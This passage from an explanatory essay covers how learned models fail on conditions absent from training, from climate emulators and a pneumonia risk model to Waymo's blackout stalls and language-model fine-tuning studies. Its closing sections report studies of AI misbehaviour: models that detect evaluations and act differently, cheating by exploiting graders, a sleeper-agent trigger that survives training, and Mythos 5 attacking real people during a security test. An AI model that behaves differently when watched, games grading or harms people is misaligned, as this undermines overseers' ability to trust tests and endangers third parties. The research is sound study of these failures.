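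That evaluation measures how well current models forecast cyclones after training on decades of them, including strong ones. It does not contradict the finding that FourCastNet failed when trained without strong cyclones.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing extrapolation in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a model, StormGen, on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas after removing 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 possible continuations of each removed storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak.

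However, StormGen was also instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. StormGen's result shows that a model can generate plausible storms beyond its training boundary on request, which is useful for testing flood defences, but not that it would have predicted them. For Harvey, the median continuation produced 268 mm of rain over two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Readers should also treat the paper with some caution because its introduction and results section give different figures for the same flood experiment.

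A model can also make good short forecasts and still give wrong estimates of how often extremes occur. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of output from a simple climate model and used it to simulate 50,000 summers. Its estimates of heat wave frequency were wrong even for events that occur about once a decade. The training data would have contained several of those, so extrapolation can't be the whole explanation. The network's short forecasts were still accurate enough to identify which runs of the climate model were heading towards a heat wave. By duplicating those runs, the team accurately estimated the frequency of events as rare as once in 50,000 years from only 400 parallel simulations.

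None of these studies retrained a newer forecasting model with strong cyclones left out of its training data. Sun and colleagues speculate that other models would fail as FourCastNet did, because those models learn in much the same way.

### Carbon dioxide and sea temperature

In the cyclone experiment, the missing storms differed from the others in several ways. In a simpler case from climate modeling, two recorded factors always changed together.

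A climate emulator is a network that imitates a physics-based climate model using much less computation. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained one on simulations with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide (CO₂) level of 1997. Each simulation had reached equilibrium, meaning that the sea and air had finished adjusting to the gas. In the training data, therefore, higher CO₂ always came with a warmer sea.

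The emulator did well when this relationship held in the test. At three times the 1997 level, which was not in the training data, its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser physics-based model.

The team then quadrupled the CO₂ abruptly. In reality, the sea warms slowly because water stores a great deal of heat. A layer of water 50 m deep that gains an extra 8 watts per square metre warms by only about 1.3 K in a year, and the lower atmosphere warms gradually with it. In the emulator, the atmosphere shifted almost immediately to the climate expected at four times the CO₂. It gained heat and moisture much faster than energy was entering it, which violates conservation of energy. The sea temperature rose at a realistic rate, partly because the emulator used a physical equation for the sea and partly because large errors in the surface energy flows happened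 to mostly cancel out.

A simple linear model shows how the training data allow this. Suppose that

change in air temperature = a × (change in sea temperature) + b × (number of CO₂ doublings),

and that in equilibrium both the sea and the air warm by 3 K per doubling. Every rule with 3a + b = 3 then fits the training data perfectly. The table shows what three of these rules predict when the two factors separate.

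| a | b | CO₂ quadruples, sea unchanged | Sea 4 K warmer, CO₂ unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 K | 4 K |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 K | 2 K |
| 0 | 3 | 6 K | 0 K |

The first rule is closest to how air near the surface behaves. The emulator followed the other rules more closely, as if CO₂ warmed the air directly.

Clark and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the atmosphere and the sea fixed and changing only the CO₂. The heat the surface radiates upwards depends on its temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but in the emulator it changed with the CO₂.

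An earlier emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, also gave too much weight to CO₂ and too little to sea temperature. Its training data covered 1940 to 2020, when CO₂ and sea temperatures generally rose together. When researchers made the sea 4 K warmer without adding CO₂, the emulator predicted only slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land. The linear model explains the weak warming but not the cooling.

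In a different test, CO₂ rose by 2% a year for 70 years. ACE2-SOM followed the surface temperature well, but the temperature and water content of the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, jumped twice instead of changing smoothly. Clark and colleagues suspect that the emulator had linked each range of CO₂ to the stratosphere typical of one of the three CO₂ levels in its training data. As CO₂ rose, it would then switch from one typical state to another instead of predicting the change over the next six hours.

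Training on more CO₂ levels did not solve the problem. The team trained other copies on the gradual increase, which made the jumps less common or smaller. These copies still failed the abrupt test because CO₂ and temperature had again risen together in their training data.

### Separating the two factors

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, addressed the cause directly by running new physics-based simulations in which the two factors varied independently. The sea warmed by 1 K a year, while the CO₂ level changed at random every 30 days. The level was

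X = 2ⁿX₀,

where n was a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level. The gas could therefore range from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times as much, whatever the temperature of the sea.

These simulations made up a third of the new emulator's 90 years of training data. ACE2-SOM was trained on 120 years, so the improvement did not come from more data. With the sea 4 K warmer and no extra CO₂, the new emulator's typical error in the temperature response was only 0.22 K. After an abrupt quadrupling of CO₂, its atmosphere changed at about the same rate as the physics-based model's.

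The new emulator also had a different network design and a rule that enforced energy conservation, so the team trained versions without some of these changes. In versions with the new design and the energy rule but no random-CO₂ data, the atmosphere still responded too quickly and had not settled into the right climate after ten simulated years. Versions trained with the random-CO₂ data but no energy rule matched the physics-based model well and approximately conserved energy anyway. The team trained only two networks of each kind, but the difference was large.

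Another approach is to use physics to calculate how CO₂ heats and cools the air, and add the result to an emulator's prediction at every step. Clark and colleagues report that when Mahesh and colleagues (2026) did this and also changed the network's design, the emulator produced the expected early changes in rain and evaporation after an abrupt change in CO₂. Mahesh and colleagues kept the sea temperature fixed, so it is unclear whether the method would work over long periods in which the sea temperature responds to CO₂.

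The new emulator has no separate inputs for methane or aerosols, the fine particles that also affect the climate, and its sea ice follows the same cycle every year. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. The random-CO₂ data do not seem to be the main cause.

The larger limitation is that CO₂ and sea temperature mostly rose together in the observed record, so researchers can vary them independently only in simulations. An emulator trained on those simulations inherits their physics-based model's errors. The network's design may help somewhat. Some models trained only on ERA5, with no CO₂ input, respond more realistically to a warmer sea than a version of the Ai2 emulator trained in the same way. No one has yet tested whether these models would separate the two effects if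 they received both inputs.

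## Which failures in medicine and on the road fit this pattern?

Climate researchers could check whether a missing factor caused an error by running new simulations and retraining their models. Investigators of a failure in a hospital or on a street usually have only the records of what happened, and several explanations may fit those records. They faced this difficulty with a model that predicted fewer pneumonia deaths among patients with asthma, and when driverless taxis stalled across San Francisco.

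### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would predict each patient's probability of death, and doctors would admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

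Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier, and most probably went straight into hospital, some of them into intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

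The treatment was an unrecorded factor, because the model's 46 inputs covered medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. If the doctors were right, it was also an omitted factor, because the records would contain very few patients with asthma who did not receive aggressive treatment.

A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma come to a hospital each year. All of them get intensive care and 5% die, but 25% would die if they were sent home. Another 9,000 patients, who don't have asthma, get ordinary hospital care, and 11% of them die. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for those without it.

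These predictions are correct while the hospital keeps its policy. Then the hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, including all the patients with asthma.

| Year | Care for the 1,000 patients with asthma | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensive care, by the doctors' policy | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Sent home, by the model | 50 | 250 |
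| 3 | Intensive care, by the model retrained on year 2 | 250 | 50 |

The model's accuracy on the old records is the same in year 2 as in year 1, so a test on those records doesn't reveal the problem. Retraining doesn't fix it either, because the predicted risk is an average over treatments, like the average over road surfaces in the braking example, and each new decision rule changes the mix of treatments.

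Recording the treatment would help only if it had varied between patients. Even if the doctors had sent 50 of the 1,000 patients home, they would probably have chosen the mildest cases, whose death rate would understate the danger of sending the others home.

Caruana stresses that the prediction is right for some uses. An insurer estimating how many customers will survive under existing care should use the 5%, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

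The team never used the neural network on patients. They assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about patterns they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that a person could change.

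Their caution looks justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the project to train a model that shows each input's effect on a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but had not yet confirmed it.

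Caruana advises against simply deleting such inputs. If asthma were deleted, for instance, wheezing is also among the 46 inputs and could still partly indicate it. Keeping the input and correcting its graph by hand is safer, but the correct value has to come from medical knowledge.

The pattern in the data is well documented. The doctors' explanation for it is an informed judgement that nobody tested by comparing treatments, and the deaths in year 2 are hypothetical.

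### New scanners and old thresholds

A more recent example comes from breast screening in London. Google's mammography system scores each woman's X-rays and recommends further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for two screening services using images from around 2016. They then ran the system on new patients in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence anyone's care.

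The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had wanted the system's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of that reader's. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, which lowered the system's rate to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

The system still separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well as it had on the old images. What had failed was the threshold.

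New scanners were probably part of the cause. Among the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose X-rays came from a newer model of Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those whose X-rays came from its predecessor. Only 4,692 of these images came from the newer model, compared with 77,840 from the older one. But the mix of patients had also changed by 2023, and Kelly and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They also found that human readers had become more selective, which widens the gap between reader and machine but cannot raise the machine's recall rate.

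*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) removed the eight-year gap by comparing three scanners that one Swiss programme used in 2022 and 2023. A commercial AI system scored 22,673 stored examinations. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the average score was 6 out of 100 on the Philips scanner and about 16 on the Siemens and GE scanners.

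The low scores led to missed cancers. With one threshold for all three scanners, the system failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two scanners together. A separate threshold for the Philips scanner reduced the 12 misses to 8, though these numbers are small.

According to an executive at the company, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. Blum and colleagues think a shortage of Philips images is the most likely explanation, but they also mention image processing and breast positioning.

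A scanner changes how a given breast looks in the image, and therefore which score is associated with cancer. Unlike friction, it doesn't cause the outcome being predicted.

A change of equipment does not always make a model perform worse. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) tested several breast cancer models on data from before and after a software update in *The impact of updated imaging software*. Two did better on the new data and one did worse.

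### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Perhaps the cars had never encountered a dead traffic light.

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. Sometimes a car also sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages.

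In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. But at a March 2026 hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency director said that problems with the cars began almost immediately and that one of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline.

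Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakes stops for cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. But SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

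A queue for remote help can explain why the trouble came on so suddenly. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If 20 were on duty and each request took a minute (both figures are invented), they could keep up with 15 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, with each car still following the same rule, the backlog would grow by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait seven and a half minutes.

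The stopped cars then made the traffic worse. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the number of signals that failed at once was new. Waymo had experience with small outages but not large ones, much as braking records might cover only part of the range of friction. However, the procedure that broke down was one that people had designed and staffed. No public evidence shows that a trained network misjudged the dark signals, so the case is little evidence of how learned models behave outside their training data.

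The training data might still be partly to blame. The requests surged just before 5 pm, when the sun sets in San Francisco in late December. If the cars were less certain about dark signals on unlit streets, each of them would have asked more often. The number of requests per crossing, hour by hour, would help to settle this, but Waymo's account and its filing give only totals.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars information that no car can gather at a single junction. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This shortens the queue but removes a human check on whether the car is right.

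The change is specific to power cuts, and cars have since stalled for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display and that some ran out of power. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets. Outsiders would need to know what the cars had encountered in training to tell whether flooding was an omitted factor.

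### What evidence ties a failure to an omitted factor?

Records of the training data are the natural place to start because they can show whether the factor was omitted. For the Swiss scanners, the public evidence is one executive's statement about which manufacturers supplied most of the images, which doesn't show how many Philips images there were.

A pattern based on few cases may be noise. In the newer pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumped at about age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, which would be another unrecorded factor, but the estimates at that age were also less certain. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump persists. If it does, chance is unlikely to explain it, though the cause could still be something other than treatment.

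Labels and data entry also need checking. The pneumonia records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0. If another hospital entered a normal rate as 72, the model would receive a value absent from its training data, even though the patients were no different. The definition of the correct answer can matter even more. Google's system found 91% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those detected at that screening, but 54% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second would record a much lower detection rate, even if the model and the women stayed the same.

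Engineers can check for a software fault by running stored inputs from before the failure through the current system. If the outputs differ from the original ones, something in the software or its settings has changed. If they match, the cause is more likely to be the new inputs or the conditions that produced them.

The strongest evidence comes from changing only the suspected factor, as far as possible, as in the cyclone experiment. To test the effect of a scanner, researchers could image the same test object on two machines. Waymo could replay the blackout in simulation with every request answered immediately, and then again in daylight. For asthma, the equivalent would be to withhold intensive care from patients at random, which no hospital could ethically do, so doctors would have to rely on medical knowledge and comparisons between similar patients who happened to receive different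 care.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause of a drop in performance before modifying a model, because the cause determines the repair. A new threshold can correct for scores that are all too high. It helped much less with the Philips scanner, where the system probably needs further training. At Waymo, extra staff could have shortened the queue without any change to a model.

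## What do language models do when a cue had only one value in training?

Researchers who study language models can easily repeat a failure with one factor changed because they write the prompts, whereas hospitals and taxi companies rarely can. Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples to make it behave as they want.

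A factor that never varies in fine-tuning may have varied a great deal in pretraining. Suppose every fine-tuning example asks for an answer in English. The examples contain no evidence about what to do when someone asks for Spanish, but the model already learned to answer in Spanish during pretraining. The braking model, whose surface input was always 0, had no such knowledge of ice. The language model is more like a driver who knows how to handle ice and then spends a summer on dry roads. The question is whether fine-tuning on English requests changes how the model responds to a request for Spanish.

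A cue is a part of the prompt that determines which behaviour is correct. Experiments have given opposite results. In some, fine-tuning made a model ignore a cue it had previously obeyed. In others, it made the model's behaviour depend on the cue much more than before.

### Flags that stayed at one value

In 2026, researchers looked for pairs of behaviours that agree on every training prompt but differ on a set of test prompts. At the start, their model followed the instructions in both the training and test prompts. The alternative behaviour was to keep doing what it had done in training, regardless of the instructions. Most experiments used a large model from Alibaba's Qwen series.

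In one setting, each prompt contained an instruction to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise, followed by the year. The year was 2025 in every training prompt and 2026 in the test. Before this training the model followed the rule in both years, and afterwards it wrote like a seven-year-old in both. Other settings used a flag that was 0 in training and 1 in the test. In almost all of them, a model trained to imitate answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, also responded to a flag of 1 as if it were 0.

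This is surprising because GPT-4o mini also obeyed the flag when its value changed. The model therefore ended up with a habit that neither model had at the start. The effect also appeared in another setting, where the training prompts asked for correct answers to school mathematics problems and the test prompts told the model to play a careless student and make at least one arithmetic mistake. After training, the model gave correct answers anyway. Before training, it had already behaved as required on at least 95% of the training prompts, so it had very little left to learn from them.

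The training might simply have damaged the model, so the team counted a result only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge. A reader then suggested that this kind of training might weaken instruction-following in general. The team added olympiad problems and a test of instruction-following to the requirement, and most of their conclusions stayed the same.

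In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were unrelated instructions for the model to follow. Most runs needed fewer of the one-value examples to produce the change than they had without the extra data, even though one might expect the added examples to keep the model reading instructions.

Training the model to imitate another model had the strongest effect. Training it on its own answers, or rewarding it for good answers, produced the same change in some settings, but less often.

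### Cues with several values

The team varied the number of cue values in a setting where a tag in the prompt named the language for the answer.

| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | English |
| Spanish | English | English, as the tag required |
| English, French, German | Spanish | Spanish, as the tag required |
| English, British English, Scottish English | Spanish | Some form of English |

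With English, French and German in training, a model that ignored the tag would have answered many training prompts in the wrong language. The model therefore learned to use the tag, and it followed the tag even for a language that had never appeared as a tag in training. The last row shows that having three values isn't enough by itself, because a model can ignore the difference between English and British English and still match nearly all of its training examples.

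The second row is harder to explain. Spanish was the only tag in training, just as English was in the first row, yet the model followed the changed tag. The team suggests this happened because pretraining included much more English than Spanish, but calls this explanation unsatisfying. They thought of it only after seeing the result.

### How much depends on the wording?

Across several pairs of settings, models were much more likely to carry the trained behaviour into the test when the prompt used a flag than when it gave a direct instruction. In one pair, the task was to refuse to write a haiku in training and to write one in the test. The flag version stated a rule with both outcomes and then gave a number that selected one of them. The direct version told the model to refuse or to write.

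With direct instructions, small changes in content could reverse the result. A model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when told to at test time, but a model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when told to mention animals.

The wording of the prompts mattered too. Developers sometimes have to train a model on answers that cheat, for instance by exploiting weaknesses in how a program is graded. One precaution is to ask for cheating in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to cheat when nobody asks. This worked in the team's experiments when the request was in ordinary words. When the request was a flag, with 0 for cheating and 1 for doing what the user wanted, the model cheated in the test at least as much as it did without the precaution.

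The precaution worked again when the researchers rephrased the test prompt, so the model could still tell the two situations apart. It had ignored the flag when the prompt was almost identical to the training prompts, and testing only that wording would have given a misleading picture of what it had learned. The researchers recommend also testing paraphrased prompts in any experiment with flags.

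### Three explanations and their problems

One explanation comes from linear models, in which weight decay removes the weight on an input that never varies. The part of the network that reads the flag might fade in the same way, since the training examples no longer require it. But those examples don't require most of the model's other skills either, and the team saw no large general loss, so it is unclear why reading the flag should fade first. Olympiad scores did fall in some cases, but as few as ten example answers often restored them, so the team suspects that training suppressed those skills rather than erased them.

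A looser explanation is that the model learns whichever behavior takes less computation. If every training answer is in English, always using English takes less computation than using a tag to choose the language. If the answers are in three languages, the model has to use the tag anyway, and following it for a fourth language takes little more computation. This explanation fits the table fairly well, but the team has no way to measure the computation saved. Training to imitate GPT-4o mini also means matching the probabilities of its particular words, and nobody can tell in advance whether ignoring the tag makes that easier.

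The third explanation is that ignoring the cue slightly improves the fit to the training data. A prompt that mentions two styles might occasionally lead the model to use the wrong one, and a model that ignored the mention would avoid those errors. This could explain some results, but not those in which the model trained on its own answers, because it already fit them as well as possible. The training error was also a poor guide to which settings would produce the change.

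The team suspects that no short theory covers all the cases. They had expected larger models to keep their original behaviour more reliably, but in their experiments the smaller Qwen models were less likely to change. They are not fully confident in this trend, because the best learning rate may differ by model size.

### Training that makes a cue matter

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced the opposite result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They built a model containing two policies, or rules for choosing an output given an input, called Alice and Bob. They then gave the model multiple-choice science questions, each labeled A or B.

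| Policy | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

To build the model, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example answers. Each of 375 questions had four answers, one for each combination of label and policy. Every answer began with the name of its policy, Alice or Bob. After this stage, the model began about half of its answers with each name, whichever label the question had.

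They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding each correct answer regardless of name. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On label B it fell from 0.40 to zero, although the two test sets contained the same questions. The model now began almost every answer as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. When they trained on label B instead, the model answered mostly as Bob, and accuracy on label A fell to zero.

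If Alice's share doubled, accuracy on label A should have roughly doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their tests, which always took the model's most probable next token and therefore magnified small imbalances between the policies. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.60.

A formula for an idealised mixture describes the process. The probability of output y given prompt x is

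π(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x),

where π_i is policy i and w_i is its share. The formula has the same form as the average over road surfaces in the braking example, except that here training changes the shares. Each policy has an adjustable score η_i, and its share is

w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j).

If training follows the gradient of the average reward while the policies themselves stay fixed, each score changes at the rate

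dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄),

where r_i is the average reward of policy i on the training questions and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice always earns 1 on label A, Bob always earns 0, and each has a share of one half. Then R̄ is 0.5, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.25 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. What a policy would do with label B appears nowhere in the formula.

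The result held for three other models. With a Gemma model of 27 billion parameters, for example, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. Several variants tested whether the effect depended on the artificial parts of the design:

- They replaced refusals with wrong answers, each one letter after the correct one. Accuracy on the untrained label fell from 0.40 to 0.15 instead of to zero, because the model could not always work out which answer to avoid.
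- They removed the labels and used two kinds of test, science questions and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy there from 17% to 34% and cut it on the science questions from 37% to zero.
- They distinguished the policies by the language of their reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of by name. Training on label B, where only the Chinese policy answered, raised the use of Chinese on label A from 40% to 95%. Accuracy on label A fell from 55% to 11%.

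Barzdukas and colleagues describe the construction as deliberately simple and artificial. They relaxed its artificial features one at a time but found it difficult to relax them all at once. The experiments show that training can make a model worse at a task it can still do. They do not show how often ordinary training produces a model with policies like Alice and Bob.

### Dates as cues

A date, like the one in the definition of grue, is a special cue because it is certain to take new values after training ends. Developers might respond by retraining regularly on recent tasks, but Barzdukas and colleagues built a model to show how this could fail.

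The questions now carried a year from 2024 to 2027. The model contained three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples, so the 2024 policy had the largest share at first, at 78%. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%, and another round on 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Each round fixed the failure on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

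The zero for 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the three policies answered questions from that year, so training that only changes their shares could not have produced any other result. The first round is more informative because the policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 both answer questions from 2025 and would earn the same reward, yet the 2025 policy took most of the share.

### Why does the cue disappear in one case and take over in the other?

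Both sets of experiments used the year as the cue, but they got opposite results. After training on 2025, the Qwen model wrote in the same style for 2026, while the model with cutoffs answered for 2025 and refused for 2026. The training data favoured neither outcome, since each model could have earned the same reward, or fitted the examples equally well, with the other behaviour.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, under the mixture formula, when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger starting share grows relative to the other. This matches the first round of the experiment with years, in which the 2025 policy began with about three times as many examples as the 2026 policy.

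Suppose the first experiment had included a third policy, Carol, that answers correctly whatever the label. On questions labelled A, Carol and Alice earn the same reward. If Carol starts with a share of 60% and the others with 20% each, then by the time Bob has fallen to 1%, Carol has about 90% and Alice about 9%. The model would then attempt about 91% of the questions labelled B. If Alice starts with the 60% instead, and the training data and rewards stay the same, their final shares are reversed and the model would attempt only about 10% of those questions.

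None of the mixtures in the experiments contained a policy like Carol. In the largest mixture, each of 20 policies answered questions with three of six labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and reduced it on the other three to zero. The cue had three values in training, as it did with English, French and German, but the model did not extend its behaviour to new values. The Qwen model already had a general rule for following language tags, and training on varied tags kept that rule in use. Training on varied labels could not elicit a rule for answering under every label, because the mixture did not contain one.

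The outcome therefore depends partly on which behaviours the model had before fine-tuning, how strong each one was, and whether the training examples require the model to read the cue. The mixture formula is only a rough guide to the Qwen results, because it assumes that training leaves the policies unchanged. It also doesn't explain the elephant and cat results.

A cue can also keep the same effect after further training that leaves it out. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, a model had learned to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared, and further training on prompts without the phrase did not remove that behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues contrast this result with their own model, in which training on one label worsened performance on the other.

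### Is real use a missing factor?

Developers train and test a model in situations they have set up. If the model can distinguish these from real use, the difference is a cue, and training may have rarely or never included the value "real use". The experiments with flags and labels suggest that the model might then behave as it did in training or quite differently.

There is good evidence that recent models can often tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably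 tell the test scenarios from records of real use when asked.

The habit has grown quickly. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These rates come from different tests than the 96%, so they do not form a single trend. But researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models reasoned more about the test situation as reinforcement learning went on, even though that training was meant to improve their capabilities.

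The 96% figure measures how often the model considered whether it was in a test, but it may not have concluded that it was. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. If the same model considered this in 90% of ordinary tasks, doing so would hardly distinguish tests from ordinary tasks.

A model may reach a correct conclusion without changing what it does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model behaves well only while it is being tested.

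Hsu and Arnesen then changed the information in the test prompts. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured greatly improved the results if the description was right and greatly worsened them if it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. The relevant cue may therefore be what a model thinks the test is about, which can't be detected by counting how often it mentions testing.

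Other experiments have found that just mentioning a test can change how some models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that two successive versions of a model can respond differently to the same cue. Hobbhahn also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test and less when researchers added it.

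Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs inside the network that the model had classed a situation as a test and that this affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior than the 96% does. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

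Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

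Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. In AISI's sabotage tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage without prompting, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. Comparing tests directly with real use would help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model before its release. Across four releases, the replays gave informative estimates of how often the models later misbehaved in real use. The rate at which the models showed signs of recognising a test was also much closer to the rate in real use than it was in traditional evaluations. Replaying conversations is harder when a model uses tools, because the simulation has to produce realistic results for the model's actions without carrying them out.

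## Can a system notice that a new factor has appeared?

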